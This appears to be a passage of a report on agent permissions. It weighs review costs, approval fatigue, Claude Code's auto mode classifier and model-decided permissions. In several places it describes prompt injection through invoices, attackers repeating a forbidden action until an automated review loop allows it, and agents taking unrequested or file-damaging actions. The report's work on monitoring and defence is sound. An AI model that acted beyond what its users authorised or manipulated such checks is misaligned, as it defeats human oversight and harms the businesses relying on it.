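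Every handoff can also fail. Suppose each handoff succeeds 99 percent of the time and a payment needs two. Both succeed about 98 percent of the time (0.99²), so about four of the company's 200 monthly payments would go wrong or stall. If three of them only stall and one reaches the wrong account, the company loses $5,000 a month. These rates are invented, and none of the works discussed here measures the actual losses from dividing one agent's job among several.

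Narrow handoffs lose information too. The reporting agent may notice that a timber invoice is twice the usual amount, but it can't warn the payment agent if it can pass along only an invoice number. The company could add a field for warnings, but free text would let hidden instructions through again, so a short list of fixed codes, such as "unusual amount", would be safer.

The furniture company might therefore split the work between just two agents. One would read suppliers' letters and propose changes to their records, but could not access the reporting database or the payment service. The other would write forecasts and prepare payments, but could not change supplier records. The company would then have to control two directions of traffic between agents instead of six, and a person would still approve new bank details and payments.

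## What finer permissions cost to set up and maintain

Dividing the finance agent's work limits the damage it can do, but leaves people with more permissions and handoffs to maintain. Separate trust levels have the same drawback. According to premise 6, they prevent enough harm to justify the extra work.

### Counting the settings

Suppose the furniture company grows to 20 agents and 12 systems, and an employee spends ten minutes each quarter checking that each setting is still right.

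| Design | Settings | Hours of review a year | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level for each agent | 20 | 13 | $400 |
| One level for each agent on each of three classes of system | 60 | 40 | $1,200 |
| One level for each agent on each system | 240 | 160 | $4,800 |

In the middle design, the company sorts its systems into three classes, such as low, medium and high risk, and treats all systems in a class alike.

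The 240 levels are a maximum, because few agents use every system. If each agent uses three of the 12 and the company denies access to the rest by default, it has only 60 levels to review, the same number as with three classes, and it can still treat every system differently.

Ten minutes may be too short. SC Media, a security news outlet, warns that companies ask managers to certify permissions they neither requested nor understand, though its article gives no supporting data. If a manager needed an hour to find out what each permission was for, 240 settings would take 960 hours a year, about half a full-time job.

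### The break-even condition

The finer design is worth choosing if

Δ*L* > Δ*C* + Δ*R*

where Δ*L* is the expected loss it avoids in a year, Δ*C* is the labour it adds, and Δ*R* is the value of the extra work it wrongly refuses.

Reviewing each setting for ten minutes a quarter costs $20 a year, so moving from 20 settings to 240 adds $4,400 a year. A wrong payment costs the furniture company $5,000. Separate levels would therefore cover the cost of their labour if they prevented one wrong payment a year and blocked no useful work.

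When valuing separate levels, the company should count only the losses that a cheaper design would let through. Approving every payment saves $8,500 a month after the cost of review, but the company can get the same saving by setting a minimum level on the payment service. Separate levels prevent further losses only where minimum levels fail, as with the supplier agent and the treasury agent.

Blocking legitimate work can cost more than reviewing permissions. If an overly strict trust level blocks one legitimate task a month, and an employee spends half an hour doing it by hand, that costs $180 a year, nine times as much as reviewing the setting. ToolFence's tests also showed that missing permissions can prevent useful work.

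### Google's move from four tiers to three

Google found that even a few trust levels can be too many. Ladenheim and King (2019) explain in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* that the company used to treat each device as either trusted or untrusted. Its new scheme began with four tiers, two of them intermediate.

Google employees chose the tier of their own device. A higher tier gave them more access but less freedom to configure the device. Employees couldn't work out which tier they needed to reach all their systems, and Google decided that the extra middle tier caused a lot of confusion for little benefit. It cut the number of tiers to three for the vast majority of devices: untrusted, basic access and highly privileged access. It also requires extra device checks for access to highly sensitive systems. These checks rarely confuse anyone, because few employees use those systems.

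The finding applies only partly to agents. An agent doesn't choose its own level, so the employees' problem mostly disappears, although an employee may still have to work out which agent can do a job. But Ladenheim and King write that additional tiers also confuse service owners and security engineers, and people in those roles would set the levels for agents. They give no figures on how common the confusion was.

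The finding is also about how many levels the scale has, whereas premise 6 depends on how many times the operator has to apply the scale. The furniture company could use a scale with three levels and still have 240 settings. Google's extra checks suggest a design with fewer settings, in which each agent has one level and the company adds separate levels only for sensitive systems. If three of the 12 systems are sensitive and five agents use each of them, the company would have 20 + 15 = 35 settings, which would take 23 hours a year to review.

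Before enforcing a new rule, Google also uses dashboards to track for 30 days how many employees would lose access. An operator could test a stricter level for agents the same way and estimate Δ*R* before any work stops.

### Over-granting and role explosion

People soon complain when a permission is too tight and blocks them, but they may not complain about a loose one until something goes wrong. Cloudflare observes that policy owners may grant too much access to avoid support tickets.

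Similarly, Claude Code users can write rules that let the agent run particular shell commands without asking, but many write much broader ones. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow every shell command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive.

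*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a similar tendency among members of the public. 203 people decided which data a simulated assistant could share with various tools. They shared too much far more often than too little, even though each question came with a warning that the assistant might ask for unnecessary data. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78 percent of the time. Only 18.7 percent of participants made appropriate decisions for at least nine in ten types of data.

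Companies often try to reduce the work with roles, which are named bundles of permissions such as "supplier editor". People may then be tempted to create another role for each exception. The furniture company might start with one supplier editor role and later want a version without bank details, a version for overseas suppliers only, and a version that can't add new suppliers. Three yes-or-no distinctions can turn one role into 2³ = 8 roles, and 12 roles into 96, nearly five times the number of agents. This growth in the number of roles is called role explosion. An administrator who can't tell the roles apart may assign the broadest one.

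The list of actions that might need a permission is growing too. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Grants that outlive the work

An agent may keep a permission after the work that justified it ends. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on a 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells access controls and so has an interest in finding gaps. Forty-two percent of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some leave credentials active until the next audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools.

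Reviewers may also struggle to tell whether anyone still needs a permission. Only 36 percent of the IT respondents could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it. Agents can also inherit the permissions of the employee who starts them, including some the employee collected over years in other jobs.

Among employees, 76 percent said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Finer permissions can't help with an agent the operator doesn't know about.

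A company with more settings will have more stale ones, but each covers less. Suppose a company has 20 agents and 12 systems, and 2 percent of its settings go out of date each quarter. With 20 per-agent levels, about 1.6 go out of date each year, each affecting 12 systems. With 240 per-system levels, about 19 go out of date, each affecting one system. Either way, about 19 agent-system pairs end up with the wrong level. Per-system levels do worse if people review them less carefully, which is a real risk when there are 12 times as many.

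### Approval prompts that people accept by habit

When the finance agent has level 2 on the payment service, the company relies on somebody reading each request before approving it. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93 percent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, though they may want a better plan rather than think the proposed one is dangerous.

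In a controlled test, Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in an artificial environment where, once per session, a prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so people doing real work might check prompts more carefully. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing most prompts with its own software.

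If reviewers of payments were this inattentive, approval would lose most of its value. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 90 percent of errors, so a review that costs $500 a month saves $9,000. At 13.6 percent it would save $1,360, and at 5 percent it would save $500, just enough to cover its cost.

Many developers say they approve permission requests without reading them closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but most said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

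Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved some actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports.

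Some users stop reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. According to The Decoder, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may be supervising by interrupting it instead of approving each action.

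*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. A request to run a script, for example, can look routine whatever the script does. Some reports involved both problems.

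Separate trust levels can reduce the number of approval prompts, because the operator can require approval only on systems where errors could do serious harm. If the finance agent needed approval only on the payment service, employees would get 200 requests a month instead of more than 10,000.

### Rules set in advance

To get that benefit, somebody has to decide beforehand what an agent may do alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people do this when they have the chance. The participants, 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

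Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Those in the last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Person decides every action | Model decides some actions | Rules set in advance |
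|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still got prompts for most decisions. They then approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that decided everything. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133.

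Yan's design can't show why they approved so many. Perhaps they felt their rules had already dealt with the danger. They differed from the group that decided everything by a statistically significant amount, but their difference from the group with the model was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved could also be due to chance, although setup would matter less over a longer period.

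Company administrators may be more decisive than these participants. But if an operator sets most of its 240 levels to "a person approves every change", it has to maintain the settings and also answer the prompts.

### Task templates and reviews of logged use

An operator can make fewer decisions by writing permissions for each kind of task. In Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, somebody defines a template once, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel", and every run of that task uses it. The number of policies then depends on how many kinds of task the company has, not how often agents perform them. If the furniture company had 40 kinds of task, reviewing each template for ten minutes a quarter would take about 27 hours a year.

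When a task starts, the agent gets only the permissions that the template, the person who started the task and the agent service all have. Resource owners can restrict these further. If the forecast template included the salary tables by mistake, an employee without access to salaries still couldn't use the agent to read them. The permissions end with the task, which prevents stale grants, but a template can still go out of date.

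To keep the templates accurate, Cloudflare proposes a Grant Review Loop that compares them with a log of what agents did. If a permission goes unused over many successful runs, the software suggests removing it. If agents are repeatedly refused a permission on tasks that fail, and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request, the software suggests adding it. A person decides on each suggestion, and any approved change applies only to future tasks.

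An unused permission may still be necessary. If an agent needs a recovery procedure at random times, once a year on average, there is a 78 percent chance that it won't use the procedure in a given quarter. A reviewer who looked only at that quarter's log might remove the permission before the agent needed it.

The method also depends on a log that many operators don't have. Only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues log or audit their agents' actions. Cloudflare gives no measurements of how much labour the reviews save.

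### Permissions that a model decides

A model can also make some of the decisions, for example by predicting what a person would choose. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a predictor that uses a participant's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1 percent of the time. When the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but these covered 25.9 percent of requests, so people would still have to decide roughly three in four requests themselves.

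Even a perfect predictor of this kind could be unsafe, because the participants often shared more than a task needed and it would reproduce those choices. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

Another approach is to have a model judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, under the name auto mode. The original version works like this:

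1. Fixed rules let through actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder.
2. For most other actions, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons about the action at more length and decides again.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

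Anthropic's own tests are fairly encouraging. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of a less favourable result, from an independent test of requests that didn't make clear what the agent could delete, cancel or restart.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | | 0.4% |
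| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff wanted | 17% | |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | |
| 253 actions under deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

With only 52 real cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 17 percent figure runs from about 8 to 30 percent. The 81 percent figure partly reflects the fixed rules, because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the model. The model missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

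Ambiguity probably explains much of the gap between the tests. Anthropic writes that in most of the misses it examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. A user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without saying that it could overwrite the shared history. An instruction to "pay whatever is due this week" is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

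A model could instead sort tools into categories, so that one rule such as "never delete anything" covers every application. In Yan's simulation of such rules, the model failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

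### Evidence that an attacker can shape

Automated decisions depend on evidence that an attacker may be able to influence. Cloudflare points out that an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, so a Grant Review Loop that approved its own suggestions might eventually permit that action. Text that an agent reads can also mislead software that tries to infer what the user wants.

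Anthropic limits this risk by giving its model only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The model doesn't receive the documents the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't affect it directly. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable.

The disadvantage is that a model restricted in this way can't check where a value came from. If the finance agent proposed a payment, the model couldn't determine whether the account number came from the supplier records or a forged invoice. ToolFence and PAuth do check this, using ordinary software.

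Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. With the permission checks off, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so these tests are little help in judging how much protection auto mode adds. Yan's classifier relies on descriptions written by whoever publishes a tool, and a dishonest publisher could describe a dangerous tool as harmless. Yan didn't test this weakness.

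An operator can reduce the danger by letting software remove permissions but requiring a person to add them. An attacker who fooled the software could then interrupt the agent's work but not gain access.

### Applications with all-or-nothing access

Some limits are outside the operator's control, because many services offer only a few general scopes, such as read, write and administer. Yan compared such scopes with human descriptions of what 120 tools can do and found an exact match for only 16.7 percent.

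A gateway can add finer rules only if it can read the calls. Cloudflare notes that network controls can often identify a connection's destination but not which record or recipient a request concerns.

If the agent only needs to read data, the company can give it a copy, as the furniture company does with its reporting database. If the agent needs to do more than read, the company may have to choose between trusting it with the whole application and giving it no access.

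### Small security teams

A small company has fewer settings. With three agents and five systems, it would have at most 15 per-system levels, which take ten hours a year to review. But it still needs a gateway, short-lived credentials and a usable log, and somebody who understands them. These costs don't shrink in proportion to the number of agents.

Automated checks on every action are harder still for a small team, which has to pay for them, investigate false alarms and explain the checks' decisions to auditors. Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design software company Canva, supports the goals of Valente and Zalewski's Beyond Zero but doubts that ordinary companies can adopt it soon, and he advises them not to try to be Google.

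Cloudflare recommends starting with one agent that has a narrow job on an important system. Once that agent has task-scoped credentials and a gateway, the operator can use the log to narrow its permissions. The furniture company could start with the finance agent's access to the payment service and keep one trust level for each of its other agents until a log or an incident gives it a reason to add more.
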